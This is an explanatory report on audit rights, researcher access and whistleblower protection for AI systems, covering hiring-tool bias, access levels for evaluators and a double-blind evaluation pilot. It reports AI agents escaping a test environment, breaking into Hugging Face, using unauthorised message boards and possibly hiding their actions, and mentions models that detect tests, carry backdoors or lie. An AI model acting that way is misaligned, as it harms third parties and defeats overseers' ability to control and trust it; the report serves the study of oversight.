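# Audit rights, independent researcher access and whistleblower protection for deployed AI systems

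## The three mechanisms and the case for them

Audit rights, independent researcher access and whistleblower protection are legal mechanisms that let people outside an organisation's management learn how its AI systems behave and what harm they do. An audit right is a legal claim to examine a system. Researcher access gives independent researchers legal protection when they test systems and, in some places, a right to obtain data from the companies that run them. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish staff who report wrongdoing or danger. Accountancy, computer security and employment law had their own versions of these mechanisms before lawmakers began regulating AI.

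The mechanisms concern deployed AI systems, meaning systems in real use. These include systems that companies sell to the public, systems that employers or government offices use on workers or citizens, and systems that a company builds and runs only in-house. The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on or for other people, though one organisation can be both.

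### One rejected application

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 4,000 applications for 60 store manager jobs. It has bought a screening program from a software company. The program scores each application out of 100, and the chain's recruiters open only those that score above 70. A 56-year-old woman with twenty years in retail applies on a Sunday evening and is rejected before midnight. The chain is the deployer and the software company is the developer.

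A rejected applicant knows what she wrote and how fast the answer came, so she may guess that nobody read her application. But she cannot see her score, the cut-off, or how the program treated younger applicants with the same record, so she cannot rule out that other applicants were stronger.

The recruiters can see the scores and know who got the jobs, and someone in their department chose the number 70. They don't know what the developer trained the program on or why a long career in retail earned a 58, and they never see another customer's results.

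Only paying customers have accounts with the program, so a university researcher can't submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the year of graduation and compare the scores. The researcher could send the chain invented applications instead, but would receive only refusals and invitations, and might face legal threats.

An engineer at the developer has seen an internal test in which the program marked down people with old degrees. The engineer also knows that managers put off the repair, but has signed a confidentiality agreement. If these four people pooled what they know, they might be able to settle whether the program kept the woman from getting an interview, but none of them can settle it alone.

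More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a large maker of personnel software. To belong to the group, each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the judge in November 2026 to break the group up, arguing that there is "no evidence" this happened to most of its members. It added that the applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not yet ruled on any of this. If Workday's description is right, an applicant can infer little from a rejection about whether the AI features were used.

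Researchers can learn more about systems that are open to everyone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 paired job postings and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between older and newer models, with only one of the 14 favouring names associated with white applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested eight consumer AI platforms by imitating a manager who asks a chatbot for help with résumés. Both studies examined general-purpose tools, so their results don't show what happens inside a product that an employer has bought and configured behind a login.

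Some problems are visible only to people inside the company. The best-known example in hiring is an internal Amazon recruiting tool that had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Outsiders had no way to put a test résumé through it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts the case from a 2018 news report.

### Accountability

If the chain published the woman's score on its website and then ignored her questions, she would know more but have no more power over the chain than before. She would also need accountability, which Mark Bovens defined in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or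 a single person, such as a superior or a journalist.

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wrote about European institutions, but writers on AI have since widely adopted his definition. It is useful for what it excludes. Transparency does not count as accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinize information released to the public. Consultation before a decision does not count either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Bovens also excludes explanations that cannot lead to consequences, which he regards as a non-committal provision of information.

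The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which can expose mismanagement but usually depend on a parliament to act on it. Similarly, an AI auditor or a university researcher cannot fine anybody, and their findings matter when a regulator, a judge or a large customer is ready to use them.

There is less agreement about who belongs in the forum. By default a developer answers to its customers, but the supermarket has filled its 60 posts, so its interest in the program differs from the applicant's. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, often acting through the courts. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum itself.

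### What counts as an audit

An audit examines a system or organisation against a stated standard and ends in a finding that someone else can rely on. An evaluation tests what a model does or can do, and need not apply a standard. A test showing that the screening program scores people over 50 an average of four points lower is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone assesses whether that gap breaks the law or the developer's promise to customers, and signs a conclusion.

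*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit, roughly, as an assessment that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards. Others use the term more loosely. *Audit Cards* (2025) counts an evaluation as an audit if an organisation carries it out systematically, and both of the résumé studies above call their work auditing. The difference matters when a law requires "an audit", because under the looser definition a company could comply by providing measurements with no conclusion about accuracy or compliance with standards.

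Red teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers try to make a system fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The definition comes from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A red team can prove that a system has a flaw, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, since the next team may be better or have more time.

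Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit, and can easily remain in force after the facts established by the audit have changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse when their underlying assumptions no longer hold. An incident investigation instead starts with a known harm and works back to its causes. If the program had rejected every applicant from one town for a month, an investigator would want to know what changed that month, whether or not any standard covered it.

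### Claims, permissions and protections

People speak of a "right" to audit, to do research and to blow the whistle, but these rights differ in real ways. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld divided such rights into four elements: privilege, claim, power and immunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this system as widely accepted, though scholars dispute its details. A simpler set of terms is enough for AI oversight.

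If you have a claim to something, someone else must give it to you. If the rejected woman has a claim to her score, the chain breaks the law by refusing it. Audit rights and rights of access to data are claims. Some plaintiffs are trying to establish such a claim under older law that was not written with AI in mind. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, alleges that a hiring platform gathered information on job applicants without their knowledge and scored them from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs say that these scores amount to consumer reports, the category that covers credit files, and that the company unlawfully gave them no opportunity to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

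A permission means that no one may stop you or sue you for looking. Research safe harbours are permissions that shield people who test systems in good faith. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the fear they address, which is that researchers risk liability for breach of copyright, of contract or of a website's terms of service. But a permission obliges nobody to help. Even if a safe harbour kept a developer from suing a researcher who tests its system, the developer could still refuse to open an account for the researcher or hand over any records.

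A protection, such as whistleblower law, forbids others to punish a person for telling what they know. If the law covers the engineer's report, the developer may not retaliate. The law may also cancel a contract that would have kept the engineer quiet. It gives the engineer no new access, because the engineer has already seen the test.

Each of these positions has weaknesses that another can make up for. An auditor with a right to documents has to know which ones to ask for, and a company can comply with every request without mentioning the most important test, but an employee can reveal it. Relatedly, Brundage and colleagues call whistleblower protection a complement to auditing because a company is less likely to make misleading statements if its staff can safely report them to a government agency. Outside researchers can pursue questions that neither the company nor its auditor thought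 to ask.

### The argument and its weak points

The general case for these mechanisms has four premises:

1. Developers and deployers hold information about their systems that other people lack.
2. They have reasons to keep some of it to themselves.
3. Other people bear much of the harm when the systems go wrong.
4. Outside scrutiny can bring problems to light at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, there is a good case for laws that give outsiders access. None is obviously false, but the case depends most on the last, which has the least evidence.

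The information gap is the easiest to defend. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a company's tests or reveal whether it softened or withheld bad results. They expect the gap to grow, partly because developers may run some dangerous systems only in-house. The strongest objection is that sometimes nobody has the information. Workday, defending an AI bias suit, says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained through the court contain no ages. But when Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward in 2025, she held that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight particular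 employers give its recommendations, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Still, a right to information is worth little if no one recorded it, so a useful audit right probably has to come with a duty to keep records or the power to run new tests.

A developer that wants to launch on time has a reason not to look for problems with its system. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a product early. But many reasons for secrecy are good. A method for scoring résumés may be the most valuable thing a small software company owns, and applicants who knew the method could write their résumés to fit it. NTIA warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse of a system. Outside access can also expose personal data. To check a lender's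 software for discrimination, for example, an auditor may need the files of people who applied for loans.

These objections are strong against publishing everything but weaker against inspection by someone under a duty of confidence, which companies already accept from financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks. The access an evaluator needs also depends on what they are testing. NTIA thinks inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, so the developer need not reveal how the program works inside. An evaluator may need far deeper access to judge how much damage a criminal could do with a stolen model, and there the security objection keeps much of its force because a company cannot take back a leaked model.

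The third premise seems clear in the supermarket case, where the applicant loses a job and the chain loses almost nothing. The Workday case counts against a sceptic's possible reply that ordinary liability is enough because harm comes back to companies through lawsuits and lost customers. The case began in 2023, and the judge will not hear argument on whether the applicants may proceed as a group until March 2027. Liability deters when victims can prove what happened to them, and the applicants are struggling to do that.

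Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This evidence that scrutiny works is encouraging but limited. The developers had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of such tests, and several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out AI assessments and would gain from more of them. Scrutiny can also do harm by giving false comfort. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking and that the public could read more into a clean report than the auditor promised.

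Small firms object most strongly to the cost, and with reason. Much of the expense of an audit does not shrink with the size of the company, so a rule that a large developer barely notices could drive a small one out of the market. Exempting small firms would leave a gap, because a firm with ten employees can sell a program that screens a million people. Auditing the developer once and letting all its customers rely on the result would save small deployers much of the expense, but it would not cover the settings each customer chooses, such as a cut-off of 70. An audit right obliges a firm to produce records, give up staff time and often pay the auditor, whereas safe harbours and whistleblower laws mostly oblige it not to act against researchers and employees. The cost to small firms is therefore a reason to draw audit duties narrowly, but only a weak reason to deny researchers permission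 or employees protection.

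## What an auditor needs to see

The staff time an audit takes and the company secrets it exposes depend largely on how much of the system the auditor can examine. Checking whether a supermarket's screening program rejects older applicants more often than younger ones requires far less access than checking whether a chatbot is lying to its users.

### From outputs to interviews

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and record its outputs. For the screening program, the auditor would submit invented applications and note which ones score above 70.

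At the next level of access, the auditor also sees output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next, then picks one. The probabilities show how likely it was to pick another. A simple classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "accept" and "reject", bases each decision on a raw score. An auditor who sees only rejections can't tell a score of 69 from a score of 12, so the auditor learns more from each query when the score is included.

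An auditor with deeper access can also examine the model's weights and activations. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and then stay fixed. Activations are the values the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes an input. With both, the auditor can calculate which small change to an input would change the output most, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little more) to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. This full access is called white-box access, and partial views of the interior, including output probabilities, are called grey-box access.

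To learn why developers built a system as they did, an auditor needs the training data, design documents, logs of real use, results of internal tests, and probably interviews with staff, because the reasons can't be found in the model's weights. In an audit of a program that screens job applications, for example, the training data might show that the developer used hiring records from firms that rarely took on anyone over 50. The logs would show what the program did with the 4,000 real applications it received, and an interview with an engineer might reveal a test that managers ignored.

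An auditor can have extensive records of what a model did and still be unable to query it. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the researchers reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

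### The case against relying on outputs

The argument that auditors need more than outputs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). As far as was publicly known at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading the answers. A modern system accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that guessing works badly for rare failures such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor who sees only the final answer also can't tell whether the model itself is harmless or a separate filter blocked its harmful output. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

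"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, data, code and internal test results. It argues that this access helps an auditor decide what to test and trace a fault to its cause. It also argues that every audit report should state what access the auditor had. A clean result from an auditor who could read the weights is better evidence than one from an auditor who had a customer account, and readers can't tell which kind they have unless the report describes the auditor's access.

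*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it produces evidence about the particular system under audit, works whatever is inside that system, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not sufficient. Cen and Alur also claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the auditor's queries are treated like everyone else's. A developer that recognises the auditor's account could treat it differently, and some models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

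Regulators have so far been vague about which level of access they want. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Each level covers access to the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed.

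| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Outline of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Adds deployment settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
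| AL3 | Adds activations and other internals, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator sets, and direct inspection of filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code's "best practice" as AL1, "the state of the art" as AL2 and "more innovative" methods as AL3. They think the leading companies can already provide AL2, but practice has fallen short even of AL1, since outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

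In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They write that some evaluators do receive model weights for high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

### Counting selections

Suppose an auditor sends the screening program invented applications from two groups, one under 40 and one over 50, with the same range of qualifications. The program selects 30% of the younger group and 24% of the older one, a gap of 6 percentage points. Before reporting the gap, the auditor has to know whether chance in the choice of applications could explain it.

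The usual tool is the standard error of a difference between two proportions, which is roughly how far the measured gap would typically move if the auditor repeated the test with fresh applications:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications in each group. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap. With 100 applications per group, the standard error is √(0.21/100 + 0.1824/100), or about 0.063. The interval runs from about −6 to +18 percentage points, so the auditor can't rule out that the program favours older applicants.

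To find the number at which the interval just excludes zero, set 1.96 standard errors equal to the gap of 0.06 and solve for n, the number in each group:

n = (0.21 + 0.1824) × (1.96 / 0.06)² ≈ 419

So the auditor needs about 420 applications per group, or 840 altogether. The interval then runs from almost exactly zero to almost 12 points.

This sample size is a bare minimum. If the true gap is 6 points, the measured gap will fall below 6 by chance about half the time, and a test of this size will then usually miss it. With about 860 applications per group, the auditor has a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many applications. The auditor can reduce the number needed by submitting each application twice and changing only the signs of age, because differences between candidates then largely cancel out.

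An auditor could establish this gap with the 840 answers and a spreadsheet, without seeing the program's weights or anything else inside it, because a selection rate is calculated from outputs alone. Some legal rules, including New York City's law on automated hiring tools, use selection rates.

But the developer can't tell from the count what to fix, because the program might be penalising graduation dates, long careers or something nobody has thought of. Finding the cause takes many more queries or a look at the training data. The count also covers only invented applicants, so to learn what happened to the real ones, the auditor needs logs that record each person's group.

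### Falsified answers and lies

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor can learn from a model's outputs by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

Their first task was close to the hiring example. They built 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, and used probes to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. The probes needed fewer queries than the 840 above, but the researchers had first trained them on 1,155 similar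 classifiers with known gaps, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar product can't do.

The second task was to catch a developer who falsifies answers. The auditor submits one input, and the developer returns the model's response to a different one, chosen so that the decision flips but still looks plausible. For example, if the auditor submits the application of a 56-year-old whom the screening program would reject, the developer might return the result for a similar applicant whom it accepted.

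Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more classifiers for this task and scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen falsified answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

When the probes were given only final decisions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of probe size or the number of queries, because a bare "accept" contains no trace of the application that produced it. On average, adding the raw score behind the decision raised AUROC by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The resulting average across all probe sizes and query counts tested was about 0.69, so the typical probe still made many mistakes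 even with a full view of the interior.

This is a serious problem for the hiring audit, since the 840 answers are useful only if they are genuine. But the auditor might get around it without examining the model's internals. Submitting the applications through an ordinary customer's account, or comparing the answers with logs of real decisions, makes falsification harder. My preferred reading of the result for narrow products is that the auditor needs some way to check the answers, and that examining activations is one of several ways.

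The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It drew on existing transcripts in which the models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

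The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer. One layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. Adding one layer therefore helped more than increasing the number of transcripts thirtyfold, though the difference between 0.92 and 0.90 is small.

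The researchers then tested the same probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has said they want to cause harm. With full access and all the data, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to about chance on two of the models. More training data sometimes made the result worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent from other lies. An auditor of a real chatbot rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

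Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can replace another. The results on falsified answers support them, but the fairness results suggest that more queries can often replace deeper access. How well falsified answers could be detected from the reply text alone varied by model, with AUROC ranging from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so a legal minimum that worked for Gemma could be too low for Mistral's model. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

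Their experiments can't settle how much access an auditor of a commercial system needs. The small classifiers took five numbers as input and learned from synthetic data, whereas a commercial hiring product may combine several models with filters and each customer's settings. The language models were much closer to real products, but the lies came from a benchmark. The researchers could also read the activations of open models directly. With a closed model, the developer supplies the activations and could falsify them too, although Goyal and colleagues expect activations from many layers to be harder to fake than one answer. Other methods might also outperform their probes with the same access.

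*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in the model, while a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

### Trade secrets, personal data and stolen models

In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The fairness results give it some support, but it looks much weaker where the auditor can't trust the answers.

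The worry about trade secrets is still reasonable. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Training data are also sensitive, because a competitor could copy how a developer selects and cleans them.

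Much of this risk exists even without auditors. Goyal and colleagues note that people with ordinary query access can extract training data from models or use the answers to train imitations. Developers already accept this risk from customers they don't know, and an auditor whose identity and queries they do know adds little to it. This weakens the case for refusing black-box access on grounds of secrecy, but the argument doesn't extend to weights or internal documents, which customers never see.

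Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access to weights, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights, which stay on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting documents with secure reading rooms at the company, confidentiality agreements, and accounts that expire automatically.

These safeguards take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues concede that even leading AI companies may lack people with the experience to run them. A confidentiality agreement works mainly by deterrence, since a court can award damages for a leaked scoring method but can't make it secret again.

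Personal data raise a separate problem because the people in the records never agreed to the audit. A chatbot's logs may contain users' medical questions, and a hiring tool's logs contain the work histories of thousands of people. Invented applications avoid this problem, so they are preferable wherever they are enough to answer the question. If the auditor needs real records, the developer can let the auditor run counts on them without taking a copy. The developer can also remove names, but removing ages would make an audit for age discrimination impossible.

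The security objection is strongest for the most capable models, because a thief who obtains the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on this problem with support from Google. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on the views of 39 experts to rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, since someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rated queries among the least dangerous overall, but high for helping people find ways around safety controls.

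Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should match protections to the type of access instead of restricting all access. They recommend vetting evaluators and giving deeper access only to those with the right clearance or a task that requires it. They also recommend logging sessions and cancelling credentials automatically when the work ends.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and the report contains little evidence about how often auditors cause leaks. Its examples include a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied its models through mass querying. Neither case involved an auditor. The framework also leaves out specialised products such as résumé screeners, where theft of the model would cause a commercial loss but pose little danger to the public.

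Strict access tiers could leave deep access to a handful of firms, because a specialist evaluation company can pass a security review more easily than a university group or a trade union can. Access levels also lack agreed definitions. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 and call for shared terms, but they put a model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A contract that promised "AL1 access" would therefore mean different things depending on which paper's definition it used.

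### The double-blind pilot

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, by design or by accident, and a good score then means little. An evaluator who queries a model through the developer's ordinary interface reveals every question to the developer. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

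In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a way to avoid both, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. One partner was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial Google model, with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

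The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The test went roughly as follows:

1. Google and the evaluator each prepared their material, and the evaluator could write its test code against a mock version of the model.
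2. Both checked the enclave's fingerprint to confirm that it was running the software they had agreed on.
3. Google sent in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sent in the encrypted prompts.
4. The enclave ran the test once both sides had approved the code, and the results went to the evaluator.

Each side also had code that it didn't want to show the other. The designers let either side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts could call only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

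An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, including GPT-2, an old model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect both a company's real model and an evaluator's real test. OpenMined makes the software that both trials used.

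The evaluation still required some trust in Google. MINT Research reports that the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because rebuilding the model from open components was too large a task, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have had to rely on Google for part of the proof. No safety score was published. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

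An enclave could also make falsified answers harder to produce, because the developer can't quietly swap in different software during a test. The auditor would still need evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The pilot tested only responses to prompts, so it made black-box testing more private but gave evaluators no further access to the model's internals. In principle, an enclave could run an auditor's analysis of the activations and release only the result, which would provide much of what Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024. The pilot didn't attempt this, and its model fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many.

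## What makes an auditor independent

The double-blind pilot kept the evaluators' questions secret from Google, but secrecy doesn't help if an auditor asks only easy questions in the hope of another contract. An audit's value depends on the auditor's freedom as well as their access. Five questions cover most of the ways a company can limit that freedom: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication, and who can end the arrangement.

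### The five questions

Suppose the company that makes the supermarket's screening program wants an audit. It asks three firms for proposals and chooses the one that was most lenient with clients in its earlier reports. Nobody has lied, but if lenient firms win more work than strict ones, most of the firms still in business after a few years will be lenient.

The fee still matters after the auditor has been chosen. An auditor that earns a fifth of its income from the developer has next year's contract in mind when it decides whether to report a gap of 6 percentage points between younger and older applicants as a finding or put it in a footnote. Free computing power, or the prospect of access to the next model, can similarly influence an auditor that charges nothing.

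The developer may also ask for an audit of sex and race but not age. The auditor's report can then be careful and accurate but of no use to a 56-year-old whom the program rejected. Limiting the dates can have the same effect, for example if the audit covers only the months after the developer changed the program.

A developer's control over publication can range from a veto over the whole report to a right to redact particular passages. Even with only a right to redact, a developer can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, which readers then have to take on trust. If the developer can cancel the contract whenever it likes, it can also end the auditor's other rights.

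An auditor can do well on four of these questions and still fail on the fifth. For example, an auditor who takes no money and is free to publish everything still can't report on records outside the agreed scope.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the investigation that followed is the best-documented test of these questions. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. They set out their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

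The arrangement looks most independent on payment. METR took no money from OpenAI, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. It needed the credits because many of the transcripts were millions of words long, more than three people could read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. They therefore depended on OpenAI for their main research tool as well as their data. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the break-in. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and that the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

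On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed publicly a day earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. They postponed three other topics on METR's public list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

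OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. By the company's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's transcripts supported the second date, but checking the first was out of scope.

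The investigators could not retrieve records from OpenAI's systems directly and had to request them. At first they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, they noted gaps in the records, and OpenAI invited them back twice, extending a planned two-day visit to six days. OpenAI also gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor who can run such a check has less need to take the company's word for what it handed over.

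OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of METR's work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, so readers know roughly where the missing passages were.

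METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it was conscious that it might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. So although METR refused a fee, it could still lose access to future incidents, which the company controlled. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which judgement calls were affected.

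METR nonetheless calls the exercise an excellent precedent because OpenAI involved outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions and shared more data when asked. Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the investigators in some depth. This was a large step beyond the usual practice of lending an evaluator a model for a few days before release. But the exercise depended on OpenAI's cooperation at every stage. METR got the better data it had asked for, but it returned because OpenAI invited it, and another company could refuse.

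Strictly speaking, the investigation was not an audit, because METR did not measure OpenAI's conduct against a standard. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei proposed that these evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside large banks.

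AI companies argue for independent evaluators on the grounds that the companies can't publish everything relevant to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of this material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

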